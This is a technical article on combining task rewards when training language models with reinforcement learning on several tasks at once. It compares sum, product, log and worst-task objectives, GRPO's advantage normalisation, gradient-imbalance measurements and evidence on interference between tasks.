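# Additive versus conjunctive objectives when reinforcement-learning a language model on several tasks at once

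## What it means to add task rewards or to require them all

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a program or a judge scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers often run this stage of training on several tasks at once, such as mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and games, so they need a rule for combining the scores into one quantity to maximise. Usually they maximise the sum or weighted average of the model's expected rewards on the tasks, which is called an additive objective. A conjunctive objective is high only when every task succeeds.

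The sum of several task rewards can rise even when some of them stay the same. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) object to average reward because strong gains on some tasks can make up for very poor results on the others. A conjunctive objective prevents this by construction, since it requires success on every task. Experiments are needed to show whether it also makes training steadier or produces a model that is better across all its tasks. The answer depends on how each objective turns rewards into changes to the model.

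### From a reward to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Viewed this way, the model is a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of output y given prompt x. A rollout is one complete output, or one complete episode when the model plays a game over several turns.

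A verifiable reward is a score that a program can check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds: a match with a known answer, the result of running generated code, and a test of a constraint such as output format. These rewards are often binary, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward on a prompt is then the success rate p, the probability that a rollout succeeds.

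To raise the expected reward, a trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters θ raises it fastest. The expected reward is the sum over all outputs of π(y | x) R(y), and only π depends on θ. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but calculus supplies a way round. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient equals

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

which is an average over the model's own rollouts, so a sample of them gives an estimate. In words: sample some rollouts, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. This is the policy gradient, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace a whole line of algorithms back to it. One refinement matters here. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and subtracting a baseline (a typical reward for that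 prompt) from R leaves the expected gradient unchanged while it can reduce the noise. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage: how much better or worse a rollout did than usual.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline from the rollouts themselves. Its predecessor trained a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with a group of G rollouts sampled for the same prompt (64 in its own experiments) and gave rollout i the advantage

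Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. The full algorithm also limits the size of each policy change and penalises drift away from a reference model, but these two features matter little for comparing objectives.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, called a zero-gradient prompt, in that step. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of G attempts, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, so it is most likely when the prompt is very hard or very easy for the model. Zero-gradient prompts are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 mathematics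 prompts eight times before any training, and on 51.4% of them the eight attempts were all right or all wrong.

In mixed training, prompts from several tasks share a batch and produce one update. Some tasks produce more zero-gradient prompts than others, so a task can supply a third of the prompts but far less than a third of the gradient. Ramesh and colleagues point out that discarding these prompts and sampling replacements does not restore the proportions, because the refilled batch over-represents the tasks that produce fewer of them.

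### The objectives and their gradients

Let pₖ be the model's success rate on task k. The additive objective is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K, and its gradient is the sum of the tasks' gradients ∇pₖ, each with weight 1 regardless of how well the model already does the task.

Conjunctive objectives come in three forms.

A joint reward applies to a single rollout that contains several tasks or requirements, and the rollout receives the full reward only if it succeeds on all of them. The expected value of the joint reward is the probability that the rollout succeeds on all of them.

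The product objective multiplies the tasks' success rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K. In its gradient, task k has a weight equal to the product of all the other tasks' success rates. If the tasks sit in one rollout and succeed independently, this weight is the probability that every other task succeeds, and hence the chance that task k decides the outcome. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log p₁ + … + log p_K, in which task k has weight 1/pₖ. The two versions have the same maximum. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the product divided by the product itself, so the two gradients point in the same direction but give steps of different lengths.

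The worst-task objective is the smallest pₖ. It puts all the weight on the weakest task until another task becomes the weakest.

Adding task rewards and requiring them all can be treated as two ends of a continuous range of objectives. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, here called q. The average is the ordinary mean at q = 1, the geometric mean (the K-th root of the product of K scores) at q = 0, and the minimum at minus infinity. Differentiating shows that a task's weight is proportional to pₖ raised to the power q − 1, where pₖ is the score on task k. If one task scores 0.9 and another 0.1, the ordinary mean weights them equally, the geometric mean gives the weaker one 9 times the weight, q = −1 gives it 81 times, and the minimum gives it all the weight. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language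 model to improve molecules on several properties together, takes the geometric mean of each molecule's property scores and justifies it as a smooth approximation to the minimum.

GRPO also reweights prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with binary rewards the plain policy gradient maximises the success rate p on each prompt, while GRPO approximately maximises 2 arcsin √p. This corresponds to a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares with the weight of 1/p that comes from maximising log p. Hard and easy prompts therefore get more weight than those in between, with a weight of 3.3 at success rates of both 0.1 and 0.9, and 2 at a rate of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the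 division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers agree, but that dropping it weakens the signal from a question with a few right answers among many wrong ones.

An "additive" run with GRPO therefore does not quite maximise the sum of success rates. GRPO's weights also apply to individual prompts rather than to whole tasks. A task with a success rate of 0.5 may consist of prompts the model always solves and prompts it never solves, in which case it gives GRPO no gradient.

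### When the goals differ, and when only the path does

Suppose training could produce either of two models, one with success rates of 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks and the other with 0.55 on both. The lopsided model scores higher on the sum (1.2 to 1.1) but lower on the product (0.20 to 0.30) and the minimum (0.2 to 0.55). For the lopsided model, a small change in the weak task's success rate changes the product five times as much as an equal change in the strong task's, so a one-point gain on the weak task would offset a loss of nearly five points on the strong one.

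This disagreement arises only when the tasks trade off against each other. If one model can reach 1.0 on every task, it maximises the sum, the product, the minimum and the joint reward, and no other model maximises any of them. Davis and Recht similarly argue that, for prompts, every increasing function of the success rate has the same optimum if the model is expressive enough, so the choice of function can affect only the course of the optimisation. They see no reason to prefer any such function to the success rate itself.

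The course of training can matter a good deal, though, when training stops after a limited number of steps. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) works out this course exactly for a toy problem in which an agent faces two situations, each with one correct action out of two. The two success rates share a parameter, so raising one tends to lower the other. The length of each task's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate, so a task that almost always fails contributes very little.

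When the rates are 0.1 and 0.5 and training follows the gradient of the sum, Schaul and colleagues' equations predict that the stronger task improves at a speed of 0.10 while the weaker one gets worse at a speed of 0.006. They call regions where this happens winner-take-all. The weaker task recovers only after the model has learned the stronger one and that task's gradient has faded. By then the weaker task is starting from a lower rate, and it improves very slowly, which appears as a plateau in the learning curve. If starting points are near zero on both tasks and spread evenly over all directions, more than half of them fall in a winner-take-all region.

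Taking the logarithm of each success rate p removes the factor p from the gradient, leaving its length proportional to 1 − p. From the same starting point, both tasks improve, the weaker at a speed of 0.117 and the stronger at 0.025, and the system has no plateaus. Schaul and colleagues present this variant as supervised learning, where the right action is known; in the toy problem, its objective is the sum of log success rates. The gradient of the product of success rates equals the gradient of this sum multiplied by the product. Maximizing the product would therefore follow the same path, but at a twentieth of the speed at the starting point, where the product is 0.05.

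The toy problem assumes exact gradients. A real run estimates them from rollouts, and when the model rarely succeeds at a task, few of that task's rollouts provide a signal for the weight 1/p to multiply.

### Three tasks at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1

Take a model with those three success rates, and suppose that success on one task is independent of success on the others.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the 0.9 task | Weight on the 0.5 task | Weight on the 0.1 task |
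|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Sum of logarithms | −3.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Worst task | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product's weights are small in absolute terms, but the hard task still has nine times the weight of the easy one, as it does under the logarithm. A gain of ten percentage points on the easy task would raise the product from 0.045 to 0.05, while the same gain on the hard task would double it to 0.09.

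*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labels the additive objective "OR" and its nested training, which joins tasks into one composite episode, "AND". The "OR" label overstates the case against sums. A true OR reward, which pays 1 for success on at least one task, would favor the easy task, with weights of 0.45 on the easy task and 0.05 on the hard one, whereas the product favors the hard task. The sum's weights favor neither. Any imbalance in an additive run comes from the size of the gradients ∇pₖ and how often each task yields a usable one.

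The joint reward emphasizes the weak task, but it produces usable gradients less often. If one rollout contains all three tasks and earns a binary reward only when every answer is right, the success rate is 0.045. A group of eight such rollouts has no success, and so no gradient, with probability 0.955⁸, or about 69%. The hard task alone succeeds 10% of the time, so a group of eight has no success 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Because a joint rollout contains three tasks' worth of text, a mixed run could give each task its own group of eight for roughly the same amount of generation. The chance that all three of those groups yield no gradient is about one in 700.

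Even when a group contains a success, the update from it is noisy. About nine in ten failed joint rollouts include a correct answer to the easy task, and GRPO gives that answer the same negative advantage as the mistake that made the rollout fail. These errors average out over many groups, leaving the easy task with its weight of 0.05. Successes quickly become rarer as tasks are added. With ten independent tasks, each solved with probability 0.5, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no success.

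This sparsity comes from the joint reward, not from conjunctive objectives in general. A trainer can optimize the product or the worst-task objective with ordinary separate rollouts by estimating each task's success rate and adjusting its weight. The hard task still gives no learning signal in 43% of its groups. Using the logarithm of the product multiplies the signal from the other groups by ten, along with its noise, and the worst-task objective has no other task to learn from. Graded scores partly reduce the sparsity of joint rewards, since eight rollouts with fractional scores seldom tie exactly. Under a geometric mean, however, a single score of zero still makes the whole reward zero.

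### The joint reward is not always the product

The calculation above treated the joint reward as the product of the individual success rates, which is correct only if the tasks' successes are independent. For two binary tasks, the probability of succeeding at both is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two successes. With both rates at 0.5, the joint success rate is 0.25 under independence, 0.5 if the successes always coincide and 0 if they never do. The joint rate can't exceed the lowest individual rate. It equals that rate, and therefore the worst-task objective, when every success on the weakest task comes with success on all the others.

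Kim and colleagues state the distinction in general form. One can combine the rewards within each episode and then average the results, or average each reward over episodes and then combine the averages. The first order suits cases where a single execution has to go well, and the second suits cases where rewards accumulate over many executions. The order makes no difference for a sum, so placing several tasks in one episode and adding up their rewards leaves the objective additive. The order can matter a lot for conjunctive objectives. In the example with both success rates at 0.5, a policy could double its joint reward from 0.25 to 0.5 by making its successes coincide, without getting better at either task. A rising joint reward is therefore weak evidence of rising skill unless someone also measures the tasks separately.

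Joining tasks can also change how hard they are. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Their starting model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two and 56.75% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that single problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The model initially solved 3.57% of chains of five. Training on those chains alone did not improve its performance on long chains, because it had too few successes to learn from. Training that began with single problems and lengthened the chains in stages raised its accuracy on chains of five to 9.82%.

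## How one task comes to dominate a mixed update: the gradient measurements

An additive objective gives every task the same weight, but the tasks can still contribute gradients of very different sizes. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured those sizes in mixed GRPO runs. They trained three small open models (the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) on two mixtures of tasks.

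One mixture covers four domains: Code (programming-contest problems), MATH (challenging mathematics problems), Countdown (reaching a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic), and FinQA (questions about financial tables and text). The other mixture contains only mathematics and varies the difficulty, from DeepScaleR (the hardest set) through MATH to Arithmetic (only basic calculations).

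Each batch sampled the tasks with equal probability, so dataset size did not affect how often each task appeared. The model answered each prompt 16 times. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the required format 0.1, and a badly formatted answer 0. Training ran for 300 steps on the four domains and 100 steps on mathematics.

### Larger gradients without more learning

Sampling noise tends to make the gradient from a single batch longer than the true gradient. Its expected squared length equals the true squared length plus a noise term, which is large in a model with billions of parameters. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the inner product of the two. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out. To save computation, they did this only for the last of the 36 attention blocks in Qwen-3B.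 The same tasks dominated when they checked the first and middle blocks.

In the four-domain run with Qwen-7B, Code had the largest gradient throughout, with a squared length up to 15 times that of MATH. In the mathematics run, the squared length of Arithmetic's gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, so the gradient was up to 5.7 times longer. The two smaller models also had imbalances.

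Squared length is the natural measure because a small step along a task's gradient raises that task's objective by the step size times the gradient's squared length. A task with a far larger squared gradient should therefore learn far faster. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared the average training reward just before and just after three points in each run, using windows of 75 steps for the four domains and 25 for mathematics. Code's gains were among the lowest of the four domains, and arithmetic had the lowest gains of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. Within a single task, however, larger gradients tended to go with larger gains.

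Wu and colleagues offer a partial explanation from optimisation theory. For a sufficiently well-behaved objective, the squared gradient norm divided by the remaining room for improvement lies between 2μ and 2β, where μ and β are constants that describe the objective's shape. A larger gradient therefore suggests more room to improve within one task, where the constants are fixed, but not across tasks, where they differ.

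Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. For Qwen-7B it fell from 61.97% to 60.48% on the four domains and from 69.67% to 66.00% on mathematics. The exception was Qwen-3B on mathematics, which rose from 63.33% to 64.20%. Most of these differences are too small to be strong evidence. Wu and colleagues report that at one setting the sampling was nearly identical to uniform sampling, yet Llama-3B's average was 2.9 points below the uniform run. Only the 3.7-point fall for Qwen-7B on mathematics is larger than that. The experiment gives no reason to favour large-gradient tasks, but it does not establish that the imbalance does harm, because no run made the gradients equal.

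### What advantages, accuracy and length leave unexplained

Wu and colleagues looked for a simpler statistic that could explain the imbalance. The average size of the advantages tracked gradient size within each task but not between tasks. At the same level of advantage, MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA. Each task's gradient also shrank as its training reward rose, but easy tasks did not consistently have larger or smaller gradients than hard ones. Prompt length did not explain the differences either, since FinQA has long prompts (1,162 tokens on average) and large gradients, while Arithmetic has the shortest prompts (105 tokens) and the largest gradients in its mixture. Response length showed no clear relation to gradient size.

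An exact formula helps to locate what remains. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of a prompt's G rollouts succeed, GRPO's update from that prompt is

g = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the average of ∇log π over the successful rollouts and s₋ the average over the failures. The factor in square brackets is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is zero when all rollouts agree and reaches 0.5 when they split evenly. The difference s₊ − s₋, which can be called the contrast, depends on how the model's parameters distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

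With binary rewards, the average absolute advantage in a group is exactly twice that standard deviation. If two tasks have the same average advantage but different gradients, their contrasts must differ. One task's contrasts may be longer, or they may point in more similar directions from prompt to prompt, so that less cancels when they are averaged into the task's gradient. Basic arithmetic problems resemble one another more than competition problems do, and perhaps one correction works for many of them. That would fit the result for Arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues did not test it, and they write that they cannot yet explain the imbalance.

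Their formatting reward is another possible cause. In a group of sixteen wrong answers where only one is badly formatted, the rewards differ by only 0.1. But after GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the badly formatted answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among fifteen right ones. A task on which the model often breaks the format could therefore have a large gradient even when its reward has little room to increase.

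### Does an easy task take over once the model has mastered it?

When tasks have separate prompts, the rewards in an additive objective cannot let the model rely on its easy tasks and neglect the others. The model does not choose which prompts it receives, and GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so success at arithmetic neither raises nor lowers the advantage of a working program. Such reliance on easy tasks is the usual explanation of dominance, and is roughly what Lyu and colleagues have in mind when they call an additive objective "OR".

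A mastered task could still dominate if its gradient stayed large, but the gradient shrinks as the model approaches certainty, and it shrinks faster than GRPO's weight on the task grows. Subtracting the mean reward leaves a prompt's expected gradient at ∇p, where p is its success rate. GRPO then divides by the reward's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a binary reward. This produces the weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) that Davis and Recht derive for very large groups. The weight reaches 10 at a success rate of 0.99. In the simplest possible policy, where a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, ∇p equals p(1 − p). Multiplying by the weight leaves √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.3 at 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.99.

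Groups of ordinary size reduce the update further, because many of them contain no disagreement. Bay and Yearick give an exact sum for the one-parameter policy. For GRPO without the division, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives an expected gradient of (G − 1)/G times ∇p. With groups of eight, the two formulas give these values:

| Success rate | GRPO's weight on ∇p (large groups) | Groups with no gradient | Expected GRPO update | Expected update without the division |
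|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 92% | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 43% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 43% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In this model, prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same expected update, and a half-learned prompt gets more than twice as much as either. At 0.99 the update is about one-eighteenth of its value at 0.5. The division magnifies the few groups that still contain a failure, which slows the fading of a mastered prompt from the update but does not prevent it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight where one answer's reward differs from the rest.

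Arithmetic had the largest gradients in the mixture, even though Qwen-7B finished with 99.2% on the Arithmetic test questions. Arithmetic's gradient did shrink as its reward rose, as the argument predicts, but from a much higher level. The one-parameter model assumes that the contrast is the same for every prompt, but in a real network it can differ greatly between tasks. An easy task can therefore supply the largest gradient in a mixed run even if the way the objective adds rewards does not increase that gradient.

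The division also explains some of the mismatch between gradient size and learning. GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, and a small rise in this objective raises the success rate p by √(p(1 − p)) times as much. The same rise therefore adds about a fifth as much reward at a success rate of 0.99 as at 0.5.

A task can have a large gradient without harming the other tasks. Under plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size, the update contains every task's gradient in full, so a large gradient from Arithmetic hurts MATH only if it points partly against MATH's gradient. Wu and colleagues argue that the harm comes through the learning rate, which has to be low enough for the task with the largest gradients and may then be too low for the rest. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the learning rate.

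### Other routes to dominance

The formulas most directly predict dominance by half-learned tasks, because a task whose prompts mostly have success rates near 0.5 almost always produces groups that give a gradient. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. In a simulated GRPO run on 6,000 one-parameter prompts, the predicted share of such groups matched the actual share almost perfectly at every step. Ramesh and colleagues found that this share also differs between tasks. This kind of dominance tends to correct itself, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the task.

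Unequal reward scales matter much more when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. In *GRPO's Main Flaw*, Cesista (2025) compares seven rollouts with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 to seven with the same pattern at −5, 0 and 5. GRPO assigns both groups identical advantages because it divides by the standard deviation. Cesista regards this as a defect, since an unusually large reward may carry information, but the division also stops a task from gaining influence merely because its scores run from 0 to 100 while another's run from 0 to 1.

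GRPO's division does not make tasks equal, however. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine long-document tasks, each with its own scoring rule, such as exact match, ranking quality or word overlap with a reference summary. They measured how much the average absolute advantage varied between tasks, using the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The ratio was 0.54 without GRPO's division, 0.34 with it, and 0.18 when they divided by a single figure for each task. Combining this last method with extra weight for hard prompts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.2 to 63.0. The gain is small, and they measured advantages, which did not predict gradient size across tasks in Wu and colleagues' runs.

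Response length affects how much each task contributes to an update when the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a mixed batch. *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that each prompt's weight is then its share of those tokens. If two tasks supply equal numbers of prompts but one has answers of 1,000 tokens and the other of 250, the tasks' weights are 80% and 20%. The original GRPO loss avoids this effect by averaging within each response first. Wu and colleagues expected length not to matter because the loss is an average over tokens, which is right for each task taken alone but not when one average covers the whole mixed batch. Yu and colleagues derive the weights but do not isolate how much they change the final scores.

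Normalising across the whole batch links the tasks, which GRPO avoids by normalising each group separately. Suppose the model solves every prompt of one task and none of another. GRPO gives all these rollouts an advantage of zero. If the algorithm instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the mixed batch, every rollout on the mastered task gets +1 and every rollout on the failed task gets −1. The resulting gradient contributions cancel on average, but in any one batch they add noise that GRPO's zero advantages would not.

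*Dr. MAS* (2026) reports related evidence from a system of several agents that search together. Pooling the means and standard deviations across agents performed worst, and computing both separately for each agent performed best. Separating the standard deviations helped more than separating the means. Each agent had its own copy of the model, so shared parameters cannot explain these differences. However, the agents all worked on one task, and a mixture of unrelated tasks may behave differently.

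Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test on separate tasks in *AgentRL*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on five agent tasks, including household instructions in text, database queries and online shopping, and standardised the advantages within each task. The full method averaged 65.0%, against 59.4% for the run without this step, in which the model also learned the tasks at different rates. It is unclear from their ablation whether that run also dropped a second technique, which uses older copies of the model to generate some of the actions. If it did, the standardisation accounts for only 1.3 points. Either way, the objective stayed additive, so a better balance between tasks does not by itself require a conjunctive one. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that standardising within tasks equalises the scale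 of their advantages but ignores differences in progress between tasks.

Gradient clipping lets a large gradient from one task shrink another task's contribution, even when the two gradients point in unrelated directions. Clipping scales down the whole update when its length exceeds a limit. If one task contributes a gradient of length 5 and another a gradient of length 0.5 at right angles to it, a limit of 1 cuts the smaller contribution to about 0.1. Wu and colleagues used a limit of 1 but do not report how often clipping occurred.

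Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. This largely removes the imbalance between a large-gradient task and a small-gradient task when they use different parameters, but when they share a parameter, the large-gradient task still accounts for most of the step. Wu and colleagues measured gradients before this rescaling, so their 33-fold ratio may not carry over to the changes in the model. They did not measure each task's share of the actual step, which would settle how much the imbalance matters.

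The remaining way one task can affect another is through their shared parameters. Yu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a small update for one prompt changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. A task whose gradient is 5.7 times longer than another's would cancel the other's progress entirely if the cosine between the gradients were about −0.18, so even a mild conflict could matter when the gradients differ greatly in length.

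The measured conflicts are generally weak. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that gradients from different domains were largely at right angles, with small cosines between them. The clearest conflicts were between mathematics and question answering, and these were confined to particular parts of the network. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also found that the frequency and size of conflicts varied substantially between parts of the network. In Yu and colleagues' runs on five domains, the total effect of other prompts on a given prompt was close to zero. They argue that helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

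Mixed training nevertheless lowered scores in their experiments. Using an improved variant of GRPO, they found that the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B averaged 52.7% over ten benchmarks after mixed training and 55.5% when they trained on each domain separately. Mathematics, code and tool use each lost 4 to 5.5 points, while science and safety lost less than one. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to interactions between domains, but the comparison does not separate the effect of those interactions from the effects of response length or the optimiser's scaling.

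## Mixed runs in which the tasks hardly interfere

Mixed training does not always lower scores as it did in Yu and colleagues' runs. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared it with separate training on each domain. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 14 million example answers. They then used GRPO to train a specialist on each domain, and merged the specialists into one model by combining their parameter changes. In another GRPO run, they mixed all the domains in every batch. The objective of this run was additive across domains, although an instruction-following answer earned its reward only if it satisfied every instruction in the prompt.

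### One mixed run against four specialists

The first comparison covered mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. Each specialist trained for 200 steps and the mixed model for 400, so the mixed model saw about half as many prompts from each domain as that domain's specialist did. It still matched or beat the specialists in three of the four domains (scores in %, averaged where a domain has two benchmarks):

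| Domain and benchmarks | Before RL | Domain's specialist | Merged specialists | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 53.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5 and v6) | 52.4 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 46.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval and IFBench) | 59.0 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 73.1 |

The 2.5-point gap in science is about five questions on a 198-question test. The mixed run took a third of the GPU hours of the four separate runs combined, partly because it had half as many steps.

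Training on one domain often helped another. The mathematics specialist scored 56.8% on the science test, slightly above the science specialist, and training only on instruction following raised the AIME 2025 score from 51.3% to 61.7%. Some of what the model learned in each run evidently carried over to other domains, which would explain how the mixed model managed with fewer prompts per domain.

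Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison with a fifth domain, in which the model uses tools over several turns. A mixed run of 1,000 steps averaged 61.2% on nine benchmarks, against 57.0% for a merger of five specialists trained for 200 steps each. Merging can lose accuracy, so this result favours mixing over merging but doesn't show how much the tasks interfere.

Comparing results on individual problems comes closer to measuring interference. Wang and colleagues list success rates for the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9. The largest gain was from 5% to 55% and the largest loss from 81% to 58%. They attribute the losses to interference from other domains. But two mathematics specialists trained with different random seeds would also differ from problem to problem, and without comparing two such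 specialists, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from mixing.

The mixed model did get worse at judging its own reasoning, an ability that no reward measured. When Wang and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own reasoning supported a correct answer, the fine-tuned starting model averaged 83.3%, the merged model 82.3% and the mixed model only 58.1%. The researchers regard this as a sign of interference. But the mixed run was longer than any specialist's, and they counted an unreadable verdict as a rejection, so longer training or trouble with the judging format could account for some of the fall. A conjunctive objective over the five training domains would not have protected this ability either, since it was not one of the tasks.

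### Nearly orthogonal updates

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, investigated why reinforcement learning on one task might leave performance on others intact. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Their main model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had 1.5 billion parameters, and their tasks were mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles.

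In one experiment the model learned the four tasks one after another, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The average relative change from the starting model was a gain of 24.9% with reinforcement learning and a loss of 23.1% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or about 8 points of accuracy in each direction. Most of the SFT loss came from logic, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. Logic was the last task in the sequence, so the model cannot have forgotten it while learning a later one, and something else must have contributed to the drop.

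Mixed reinforcement learning gained 12.6% in the same setting, half as much as training on the tasks in sequence. Zhu and colleagues suggest gradient imbalance as a possible cause but did not test it. The shortfall nearly disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. Across six benchmarks, separate specialists then gained 9.3 points on average, the mixed model 8.9 and the sequentially trained model 10.2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.5, 5.6 and 7.5 points, respectively.

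They then compared the parameter changes that different tasks produced. Under reinforcement learning, the cosine between two tasks' changes was about 0.00001, roughly what two random directions in a billion-dimensional space would have. Under SFT, its absolute value ranged from about 0.1 to 1, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. The changes under SFT were also more than two hundred times longer than those under reinforcement learning (7.4 against 0.03).

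Their explanation begins with GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within a group. Write sₖ for ∇log π of rollout k and s̄ for the group's average. Subtracting s̄ from every sₖ then changes nothing:

(1/G) Σ Aₖ sₖ = (1/G) Σ Aₖ (sₖ − s̄).

In reinforcement learning, as in Bay and Yearick's formula, what the answers to one prompt have in common cancels, leaving only their differences. If V₁ and V₂ are the typical lengths of these differences on two tasks, the expected inner product of the tasks' gradients has magnitude at most V₁V₂. SFT has no such cancellation, so its corresponding limit is the product of the full gradient lengths. Zhu and colleagues measured differences of about 0.01 and SFT gradients of about 7.1, so their limit on interference is far lower for reinforcement learning.

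This theorem, though, limits the size of the gradients, not the angle between them. The same steps show that each task's own gradient has an expected length of at most V, so the limit would hold even if the two gradients pointed in opposite directions. A small V slows a task's own learning as well as the damage it does to other tasks.

Zhu and colleagues separately argue that gradients from different tasks are nearly orthogonal because their rollouts are independent samples, and independent random vectors in a very large space are nearly orthogonal. But independent sampling does not guarantee this. Two halves of one task's batch are also independent samples, and Wu and colleagues could measure gradient size only because the gradients from such halves share a direction. Zhu and colleagues' paper also bounds the cosine between the two tasks' gradients, but the bound is small only if the differences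 sₖ − s̄ on the two tasks are already nearly unrelated. The near-orthogonality is therefore an empirical result for these tasks and does not follow from how GRPO works.

A more practical test is to add the updates together. In what Zhu and colleagues call Parallel-RL, each task gets its own run from the same starting model, and the final model is the starting model plus the sum of the parameter changes. At 1.5 billion parameters, the summed model kept 94.2% of the specialists' accuracy, but the starting model would already score about 77% on this measure. The specialists gained 9.3 points over the starting model, and the summed model gained 6.6. Brief further training on 5% as many samples raised that gain to 10.7 points. Removing one task's update from the sum lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised it on the others by 0.6, which is good evidence that each update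 mostly helped its own task. Summing SFT updates in the same way left the model 9.2 points below its starting level.

Ren et al. (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, offer another reason for the contrast with SFT, which is that reinforcement learning changes the model less as it converges. This agrees with the calculation for GRPO, in which a task's update fades as its success rate approaches 1. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* found, in experiments on a model that handles images and text, that reinforcement learning on one task after another preserved earlier skills and performed about as well as training on all the tasks together.

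### Gains from removing conflicts

Ordinary mixing did much worse in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, in which Cai, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) scored the chat responses. The mixed Qwen model averaged 58.9 on mathematics, where a mathematics specialist averaged 61.3, and 38.0 on chat, where a chat specialist averaged 47.9.

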